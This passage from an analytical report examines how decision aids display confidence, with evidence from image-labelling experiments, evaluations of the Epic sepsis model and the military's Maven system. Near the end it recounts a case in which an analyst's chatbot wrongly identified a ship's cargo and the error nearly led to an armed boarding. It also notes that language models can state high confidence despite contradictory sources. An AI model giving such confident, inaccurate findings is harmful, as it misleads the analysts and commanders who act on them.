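| Sets of about 91 answers | 52% | 41% | 30% | 51% |

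Of the aids, the sets did best on hard images, but in the second row people did just as well without help. The researchers suggest withholding predictions in such cases. In use, an aid would have to identify these cases without the correct labels, which the researchers used to sort images into easy and hard.

The advantage of the sets also depended on their coverage. For the chosen hard images, the sets contained the right answer 90% of the time, while the model's top answer was almost never right. In the earlier tests with noisy images, coverage fell from the intended 80% to 30% and the sets did not grow, so operators could not expect the same benefit from them.

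Across all images, accuracy was 66% with sets, 64% with ten answers, 63% with one and 41% with no aid. Participants had no strict deadline and took about 20 minutes for 16 images, or 75 seconds each. Under heavy workload, a small average gain would hardly justify reading dozens of answers.

### Trends over time

A trend display can warn an operator that an aid's confidence is falling before it crosses her threshold. The pilots' icing display showed the trend, but the comparison group saw neither the trend nor the current confidence figure, so the benefit may have come from the current figure alone.

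Chen, Luo and Sra (2025), in *Engaging with AI*, tested displays with 108 people who made decisions about meals for diabetes. Two groups had 18 people each. One saw how confident the aid was, along with their own confidence, and the other saw a chart of how well they and the aid had performed over time. Accuracy rose significantly in the group that saw confidence levels (p = 0.004) but not in the group that saw the chart (p = 0.092), although the researchers calculated the same information load for both displays.

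These results do not show that the confidence levels worked better, because they come from separate tests on two small groups. The chart also showed past performance rather than changes in confidence. An organisation could display such a chart only if it knew whether earlier answers were right.

### Showing the cause of low confidence

Two flags can both show 30% but call for different actions. In one file, a clear photograph shows an ambiguous shape, and four minutes of close examination may settle the matter. In another, the photograph is missing, and the analyst would do better to request a new one. If she would otherwise spend four minutes on each of 20 files with missing photographs, a "no photograph" note would save her 80 minutes, enough to examine 20 other files.

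The note could also lead her to count the same problem twice. Suppose 30% is the correct probability and already allows for the missing photograph. If she lowers it to 15%, she drops a flag that she should forward, with an average loss of 0.5 units. Designers could avoid this by stating that the figure already accounts for the missing input, provided they have checked its calibration on cases with that input missing. If the figure is calibrated only on complete files, the note is a useful warning, but she cannot work out from it how far to adjust the figure.

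Experiments have tested only parts of this idea. Du and colleagues describe one by Bagheri and Jamieson, who told people that an automated monitor's reliability depended on the context. Participants also had to track a target and manage fuel. They showed no clear gain in trust or performance over people in an earlier study who did not have this information. The information gave the share of faults the monitor detected, the kind of figure Du and colleagues found hard to use.

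Markus and colleagues cite work by Lim and Dey in which showing people that an aid's inputs were highly uncertain reduced their confidence and trust in it. Lower trust helps when the displayed figure is too high but is harmful when the figure already reflects the poor inputs. Neither experiment placed a named cause beside a calibrated figure, so it is unknown whether operators would use the cause to choose their next step or just follow the aid less.

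## Evidence from deployed systems in hospitals and armed forces

Hospitals that use a warning score also record what happens to their patients, so researchers can compare the scores with outcomes. Armed forces publish much less about their decision aids, and most public accounts come from journalists.

The best-studied hospital score is the Epic Sepsis Model. Sepsis is a life-threatening condition in which the body's response to an infection damages its own organs, and early treatment saves lives. Epic Systems, an electronic health records vendor, released the model in 2018. It gives each patient a score from 0 to 100 every 15 minutes and displays an alert when the score reaches a threshold the hospital has set.

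### The first sepsis score

Epic built the first version of its sepsis prediction model on data from more than 400,000 patient encounters at three health systems, according to Healthcare Innovation's *Sparking Debate, Researchers Question Validity of Epic’s Sepsis Prediction Model*. In Michigan Medicine's *Study of 24 U.S. hospitals shows onset of COVID-19 led to spike*, Karandeep Singh, a researcher who studied the model, described the score as the patient's percent chance of developing sepsis within the next six hours, which would make a score of 6 a 6% chance.

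In 2021, researchers at Michigan Medicine, the University of Michigan's health system, published a test on 38,455 hospital stays from 2018 and 2019. They counted a score of 6 or more as an alert.

| | Sepsis | No sepsis | All stays |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alert | 843 | 6,128 | 6,971 |
| No alert | 1,709 | 29,775 | 31,484 |

The model raised an alert in 18% of all hospital stays but missed two thirds of the sepsis cases, and 12% of the alerts were correct. Its AUROC was 0.63, not far above the 0.5 expected from chance. The researchers also judged its calibration poor, based on plots of predicted against observed risk. The 12% figure is not enough to judge calibration because it combines all scores of 6 or more over the whole hospital stay, whereas each score refers to only six hours.

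The alerts added little to what clinicians already knew. Only 183 of the patients the model correctly flagged had not received timely antibiotics, or one for every 38 hospital stays with an alert.

Epic had reported better results. In the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, one of the Michigan researchers said that Epic's analysis was not wrong but used a different definition of sepsis, based on billing codes, which he considered imprecise. The measured accuracy of a sepsis model therefore depends on which definition the evaluators choose, unlike that of most image classifiers, where everyone agrees on the right answer.

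A later study of 77,000 adults found that the model used information about treatments that clinicians order only once they suspect sepsis (University of Michigan, *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection*, 2024). When the researchers kept only the scores from before treatment began, the AUROC fell from 0.62 to 0.47. The score partly reflected what clinicians already suspected, so an analyst who treats such a score as a second opinion counts her own suspicion twice.

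The number of alerts also changed with the mix of patients. When COVID-19 arrived, alerts rose sharply across 24 American hospitals, even though they had fewer patients after cancelling elective surgery. The rise alone doesn't show that the score became miscalibrated, since the remaining patients were probably sicker and some of the extra alerts may have been right. To find out, a hospital would have to compare scores with outcomes separately for these patients.

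### The revised model

Epic released a second version of its sepsis model in 2022. It replaces the original's single weighted formula with a combination of many small decision trees, and a hospital can retrain it on its own past patients. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, list using antibiotics as a predictor among the likely causes of the first version's poor results, and report that the new version addresses earlier concerns about method. By August 2025, 95 organisations with 731 hospitals were using the new version, while more than 100 organisations still used the first.

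Three evaluations appeared in 2026: the one by Wong and colleagues; *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, by Dutta, McMurry and colleagues; and a preprint, *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, by Tuttle, Maas and colleagues. In the last two, the model ran in the background and clinicians did not see its scores. The table counts each hospital stay once and uses alert thresholds that catch about 60% of sepsis cases.

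| Evaluation | Stays | Model | AUROC | Flagged stays with sepsis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wong and colleagues | 227,091 in four health systems | Locally tuned, alerts visible | 0.82 to 0.92 | 13 to 26% |
| Dutta and colleagues | 198,494 in nine hospitals | Locally trained, scores hidden | 0.89 | 20% |
| Tuttle and colleagues | 31,951 in three hospitals | Not adapted, scores hidden | 0.86 | 14.5% |

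The new version discriminates better than the old one. Wong and colleagues also calculated the old score for the same patients. Its AUROC was 0.65 to 0.84, and 7 to 14% of the stays it flagged involved sepsis. In an earlier emergency department test, published in 2025, Currey and Tarabichi found an AUROC of 0.90 for the new version and 0.77 for the old one.

The new version also seems to depend less on clinicians' suspicions. When Wong and colleagues kept only scores from before the first order for antibiotics, a lactate test or a culture, the AUROC fell by no more than 0.03 at any site. Dutta and colleagues conclude that restricting the scores in this way caused no significant loss, but when they used only scores from before the first lactate test, the AUROC for their main definition of sepsis dropped from 0.89 to 0.75. Clinicians routinely order a lactate test when they suspect sepsis,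 so some of the model's predictive performance may still come from their suspicions.

Dutta and colleagues found that the score predicted sepsis within the next eight hours with an AUROC of 0.90 in emergency departments, 0.82 on wards and 0.76 in intensive care. Nearly all intensive-care patients have abnormal readings, which makes it harder to distinguish those who will develop sepsis from those who won't. The score therefore discriminates least where patients are most ill and staff receive the most data about each one.

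### A score that looks like a percentage

The second version's score still runs from 0 to 100 but is no longer a probability. Dutta and colleagues state that a score of 60 does not mean a 60% risk, and Tuttle and colleagues also warn that the score is not an absolute probability. A nurse who sees "60" could easily read it as a percentage.

To test the scores as probabilities, Dutta and colleagues rescaled them to run from 0 to 1, compared them with outcomes, and found an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.05. They call this calibration relatively poor, although the error is far below the 0.40 of satellite classifiers under cloud. Only 2.9% of stays involved sepsis, so a display that showed 0% for every patient would have a lower ECE, 0.029. When an event is rare, even an uninformative display can have a low ECE, so evaluators need to look at the high scores separately.

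The high scores were much too high to be read as percentage chances of sepsis. At every threshold Dutta and colleagues chose, no more than half of the flagged stays involved sepsis. If the scores were percentages, at least 80% of the stays that reached 80 should have involved it. This comparison makes the scores look somewhat worse than they are, because it apparently uses each stay's highest score, and the highest of many noisy scores overstates the risk even when the scores are right on average.

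The same score also means different things in different hospitals. To catch 60% of sepsis cases, Wong and colleagues had to set the threshold at 14 at the University of Michigan and at 37 at Emory Healthcare. Sepsis occurred in 13% of the flagged stays at Michigan and 25% at Emory. At these thresholds, a score of 20 would trigger an alert at Michigan but not at Emory, so a doctor who had learned to ignore that score at Emory would have to stop doing so at Michigan.

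A hospital could avoid these problems by converting its scores into observed risks. At the hospitals that Dutta and colleagues studied, 11.4% of stays with a score of 9 or more involved sepsis, so the screen could display "about one in nine patients at or above this score develops sepsis". The hospital would need a separate conversion for patients admitted through the emergency department, where 19.5% of stays with a score of 18 or more involved sepsis. These figures cover everyone at or above a threshold, so a patient well above it is at higher risk than the message suggests.

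Even a careful conversion is correct only for one definition of the disease. Dutta and colleagues applied three common definitions to the same stays.

| Definition | Stays with sepsis | AUROC | Flagged stays with sepsis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sepsis-3, used in research and in training the model | 2.9% | 0.89 | 11.4% |
| SEP-1, used for hospital quality reports | 1.2% | 0.94 | 6.8% |
| Adult Sepsis Event, used for public health surveillance | 2.0% | 0.85 | 5.9% |

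The flagged shares use the threshold that best balances misses and false alarms. A figure calibrated to Sepsis-3 would be about double what it should be for a hospital that counts cases by the surveillance definition. The definition with the highest AUROC has a lower share of correct alerts than Sepsis-3 because it counts fewer cases.

### Alert burden

Staff see many scores for each patient. Suppose a ward has 30 patients, none with sepsis, and the model scores each of them every 15 minutes. It produces 2,880 scores a day, and if 95% are correctly below the threshold, the other 144 are false positives. Wong and colleagues found that this percentage was between 94 and 96% when they judged each score by whether sepsis followed within 12 hours.

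Most hospitals would not show 144 separate alerts. If the 144 scores come from four patients who each stay above the threshold for nine hours, and the software mutes a patient's alerts for eight hours after each one, the staff see eight alerts. Wong and colleagues report that such a rule greatly reduces the total. Most of the remaining alerts are still false, though. Wong and colleagues estimate that without muting, staff would have to handle or silence 21 to 35 alerts for each case of sepsis that occurs within 12 hours.

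Tuttle and colleagues show how much the choice of evaluation unit matters. The usual evaluation counts each stay once, using the highest score from the eight hours before sepsis began or, for patients without sepsis, from the whole stay. Tuttle and colleagues also evaluated the scores as they arrived. For each hour of a stay, they took the highest score from the previous two hours and checked whether sepsis followed within the next eight.

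| Measure | One result per stay | One result per hour |
|---|---|---|
| AUROC | 0.86 | 0.62 |
| Alerts that were right | 14.5% | 4% |
| False alerts for each true one | 6 | 24 |

The right-hand column is closer to a clinician's experience, because she must decide about one alert at a time without knowing whether sepsis will occur. Short stays also improve the figures in the left-hand column, since patients without sepsis typically stayed less than five hours, which gave the model few chances to raise a false alert.

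The drop to 0.62 is larger than others have found. With each score counted separately, Wong and colleagues report 0.75 to 0.85 for a 12-hour horizon, and Dutta and colleagues report 0.84 for eight hours. Local training is one possible cause. Another is that Tuttle and colleagues calculated the AUROC for each hour after admission and then averaged the results. Sepsis is most common soon after admission, when scores are also high, so pooling all hours raises the AUROC partly because the model distinguishes early hours from late ones. Averaging by hour removes this effect and measures only how well the model distinguishes between patients at the same stage of their stay.

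Muting can also hide a true alert. Suppose a patient triggers a false alert at 8 a.m. and the software mutes her alerts until 4 p.m. If she begins to develop sepsis at 1 p.m. and her score climbs from 30 to 70, nobody sees a new alert. When Tuttle and colleagues simulated an eight-hour mute, the AUROC fell to 0.53, close to chance. A hospital could instead let a large rise in the score override the mute, but none of the three evaluations tested this.

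More false alerts can be acceptable if missing a case is harmful enough. With 11.4% of flagged stays involving sepsis, responding to every flag reduces the average harm if a missed case is at least eight times as bad as a needless examination. Many clinicians would accept that for a deadly disease. But the calculation assumes that a needless examination does the same harm however busy the ward is, and on a busy ward it takes time from another patient.

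### When an alert changes the outcome

A live alert prompts staff to act, and their actions can change the record researchers use to judge the alert. This can make the model look worse or better than it is.

A decision aid's calibration looks worse when treatment works. Suppose an aid correctly estimates a 20% chance of sepsis for each of 1,000 patients, and the staff treat everyone above 15%. If treatment prevents half of the 200 expected cases, the hospital records 100, and the aid appears to have overstated the risk by ten percentage points. *Post-Market Surveillance of Predictive Decision Support Tools*, a 2026 paper, points out that this bias grows as the model becomes more successful.

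Ordinary recalibration would then do harm. Developers who trust the record would lower the displayed figure from 20% to 10%, which is below the staff's threshold. Staff would no longer give these patients early treatment, and 200 of the next 1,000 would develop sepsis. The underlying problem is that predictions derived from patients whom no alert affected may no longer hold once staff act on them (Van Calster, Steyerberg and colleagues, 2023, *There is no such thing as a validated prediction model*).

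Hospital records can also overstate a model's accuracy. Under the Sepsis-3 definition, a patient counts as having sepsis if clinicians order a culture and antibiotics and the patient's organs show signs of failing. Suppose 100 patients trigger an alert, 12 of them have sepsis, and staff order cultures and antibiotics for all 100. Six more patients have failing organs for some other reason and now also meet the definition, so 18% of the alerts are recorded as correct when the true share is 12%. *External validation of the Epic sepsis predictive model* (Ostermayer, Braunheim and colleagues, 2024), a study of the model's first version, acknowledges that alerts may have prompted such orders, since the alert was active throughout. It nevertheless found the model hardly more useful than a random alert.

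Wong and colleagues acknowledge the same risk but argue that it was probably small, because the recorded rate of sepsis did not change when the new version went live and all the hospitals had already used alerts from the old one. However, the recorded rate would also stay the same if alerts prevented five cases and created five false labels, and the accuracy figures would then be wrong. The comparison between versions may also be biased, because clinicians saw alerts only from the new version while the old one ran in the background. Any false labels caused by those alerts would have favoured the new version.

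Dutta and colleagues and Tuttle and colleagues hid the scores, which avoided both distortions and makes their results especially useful. But a hospital cannot hide the scores once it relies on the model. Wong and colleagues could not test both versions silently because their hospitals needed the alerts for patient care.

*Post-Market Surveillance of Predictive Decision Support Tools* discusses withholding the output for randomly chosen patients, which would give an unbiased estimate. In the earlier example, estimating the true sepsis rate of 20% with a standard error of two percentage points would require withholding alerts for 400 patients. About 80 of them would develop sepsis, and alerts might have prevented 40 of those cases. The paper raises the same ethical objection, that clinicians may come to depend on the aid, which may put patients at risk when its output is withheld.

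*Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models*, a 2025 paper, instead recommends models that predict the outcome under a stated treatment. The display could show "20% without antibiotics, 10% with them", and evaluators would compare each figure with the outcomes of patients who received that treatment. They would have to adjust for doctors treating sicker patients more often, unless the data came from a randomised trial.

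Accuracy, however measured, does not show whether patients benefit. Dutta and colleagues found only one study suggesting that this model improves outcomes. In that study, the odds of dying from sepsis in hospital fell by 44% after an alert based on the model's first version went live. But the study was a before-and-after comparison that identified cases from billing codes. Greater attention to sepsis may have led staff to record milder cases, which would lower the death rate by itself.

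### Maven and the time to review a target

The United States military uses Palantir's Maven Smart System to analyse intelligence and select targets. In GZERO Media's *How the US military uses AI to "find, fix, and finish" targets* (2026), the Bloomberg reporter Katrina Manson says the system takes in more than 179 data feeds. She reports that it could process about 1,000 targets a day at first, and 5,000 after the military added large language models, including Anthropic's Claude.

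These are figures for targets that the system can process, not for strikes. A 2026 commentary in War on the Rocks uses a different number, the thousand strikes in 24 hours widely reported from the war between the United States and Iran, and calculates that this leaves about 86 seconds per decision. That would be true only if one person or team decided on every strike in turn. The time available depends on staffing:

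time per target = (people on duty × 24 hours × share of time spent reviewing) / (targets per day × reviewers per target)

None of the accounts gives the number of reviewers, so the table uses invented staffing levels. The last column assumes that two people review each target and that each spends half her time on reviews.

| People on duty at all hours | 1,000 targets a day | 5,000 targets a day | 5,000 a day, two reviewers at half time |
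|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 86 seconds | 17 seconds | 4 seconds |
| 20 | 29 minutes | 6 minutes | 86 seconds |
| 100 | 2.4 hours | 29 minutes | 7 minutes |

The reported numbers could therefore reflect anything from a glance at each target to a thorough examination. If the number of targets rises fivefold and the military doesn't add reviewers, the time available for each target falls to a fifth. Spending ten minutes on each of 5,000 targets a day takes 833 hours of work. If a person can review for six hours in a shift, that requires 139 people, compared with 28 for 1,000 targets.

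Manson also describes an army artillery targeter who began as a sceptic and later found himself clicking "accept, accept, accept" as targets appeared, with little information about why the system had flagged them. This resembles the over-reliance seen in experiments, but agreement alone does not show that he relied on the system too much. If 99 of every 100 targets were right and he could not tell which one was wrong, accepting them all could be his best option. Manson does not report how many wrong targets the targeter accepted.

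GZERO Media does not report whether he saw a confidence figure beside each target, or whether anyone had tested such a figure against outcomes. Maven may still have one, and the military may have tested it.

The number of feeds does not indicate the quality of the evidence, because several may relay the same satellite image. Manson does not report whether the developers tracked where the data came from.

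### The strike on the Minab school

In 2026 a strike hit a school in Minab, Iran, and reportedly killed 168 people, including schoolchildren. Gupta (2026), in *There is no battlefield exception to human-centered AI*, an opinion article from April, summarises what Reuters and the *Washington Post* had reported by then. The claims have different standing:

- American investigators believed that United States forces were responsible, according to Reuters.
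- The school was on an American target list, and the military used Maven to suggest targets, supply coordinates and rank targets by importance, according to the *Post*.
- A preliminary Pentagon review, cited by the *Post*, found that an intelligence error about the location was the probable cause. A full investigation was still under way.
- Nobody had established that Maven nominated the school. A former senior defence official warned the *Post* against assuming it, because the site had probably been on target lists for years.

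The case illustrates how an out-of-date record could make a calibrated confidence figure misleading, though it is not evidence that Maven gave a wrong recommendation, let alone that it displayed too high a confidence. Suppose a database lists a building as a barracks although it has since become a school. An aid that compares a new image with the database could correctly identify the listed building and display 98% confidence in the match. A commander could read "98%" as the probability that the building is a barracks, which nobody has calculated. The display would need to state what the figure measures and how old each record is.

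### The near-boarding of a Chinese vessel

CNN reported the second case on 18 September 2026, citing four anonymous sources. According to The Straits Times' *Flawed AI-linked intel almost led US to board China ship* (2026), American forces in the Middle East prepared to intercept a Chinese ship because of an intelligence report that it was carrying components related to nuclear weapons. Officials called off the operation when they found that an analyst's chatbot had misidentified the cargo. One source called the intelligence report "entirely false".

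Hindustan Times' *How AI ‘almost started a war’ between US and China* relays more of CNN's account, which gives this sequence:

1. An analyst asked a chatbot about intelligence reporting on the ship's manifest.
2. The chatbot combined public information with secret intercepted signals and reached the wrong conclusion about the cargo.
3. The analyst used AI again to turn the findings into a standard intelligence report, and sent it out.
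4. Commanders planned for armed personnel to board the ship, and military aircraft were already in the air.

CNN's sources did not make clear whether the chatbot was a commercial or government product. CNN did not name the real cargo or the ship's destination, although Homeland Security Newswire's *The Data Is the Target* describes the supposed components as bound for Iran. Central Command, which oversees American forces in the region, did not immediately respond to questions about the incident.

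The third step matters most for confidence displays. If the chatbot had stated a confidence of 55%, the analyst would have seen it, but the commander would have seen it only if the standard report included it. Without that, even an accurate figure could not have helped the commander decide about the boarding. The published accounts do not show whether the chatbot or the report gave any confidence figure, so the case is not evidence that either overstated it. Overconfidence is plausible, however, because in tests some language models still state high confidence when their sources contradict each other.

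The case also shows that a check outside the aid can catch an error. Officials had time to find the error before anyone boarded the ship because intercepting a ship takes hours or days. A reviewer with 86 seconds for each target would not have had that time.

### What the two kinds of record can show

| | Sepsis model | Maven and the analyst's chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| What counts as a correct output | A published definition, applied to every stay | No definition in the press accounts |
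| Published outcomes | Flagged and unflagged patients | Single incidents |
| Who has examined the outcomes | Independent researchers | Officials, in internal reviews |
| Confidence that the user sees | A score from 0 to 100 that is not a percentage | Not reported |

The hospital evidence has serious faults, but researchers can describe them and estimate their size because they have data on every patient. For the military aids, the public doesn't know how many outputs there were or what share were wrong.

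A single incident cannot show how often an aid is wrong at a given displayed confidence. Suppose an aid displays 95% on each of 5,000 targets. If it is perfectly calibrated, it is wrong about 250 of them, so a disastrous error at 95% confidence is to be expected. If it is right only 85% of the time, it is wrong about 750. The press may learn of only one error in either case. The number of published incidents does not reveal the error rate either, because journalists are more likely to hear of an error that kills many people or nearly starts a war than of one that sends a missile into an empty shed.

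Incident reviews can show how an error travels through an organisation. According to a commentary in War on the Rocks, the review of a mistaken American strike in Kabul in 2021 reconstructed what the analysts had seen and assumed. The commentary argues that such reviews will fail if nobody can trace how an AI system arrived at a target. For a confidence display, the log would also have to preserve the figure as it appeared on the screen, the inputs available at the time and the operator's response. Otherwise investigators could not tell a wrong figure from a correct one that the operator misread or had no time to read.

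To measure calibration, the military would need to check a random sample of outputs, including targets that nobody struck. A sample of 100 targets, each given 95% confidence, would be enough to reveal a large fault, because a calibrated aid would misidentify about 5 of them and an aid with 85% accuracy would misidentify about 15. Establishing the truth is harder than in a hospital. A strike may destroy the evidence of what a building contained, and confirming that the building was destroyed does not show that it was the right target. The military would therefore have to check the sample before any strikes, against sources that the aid had not used.
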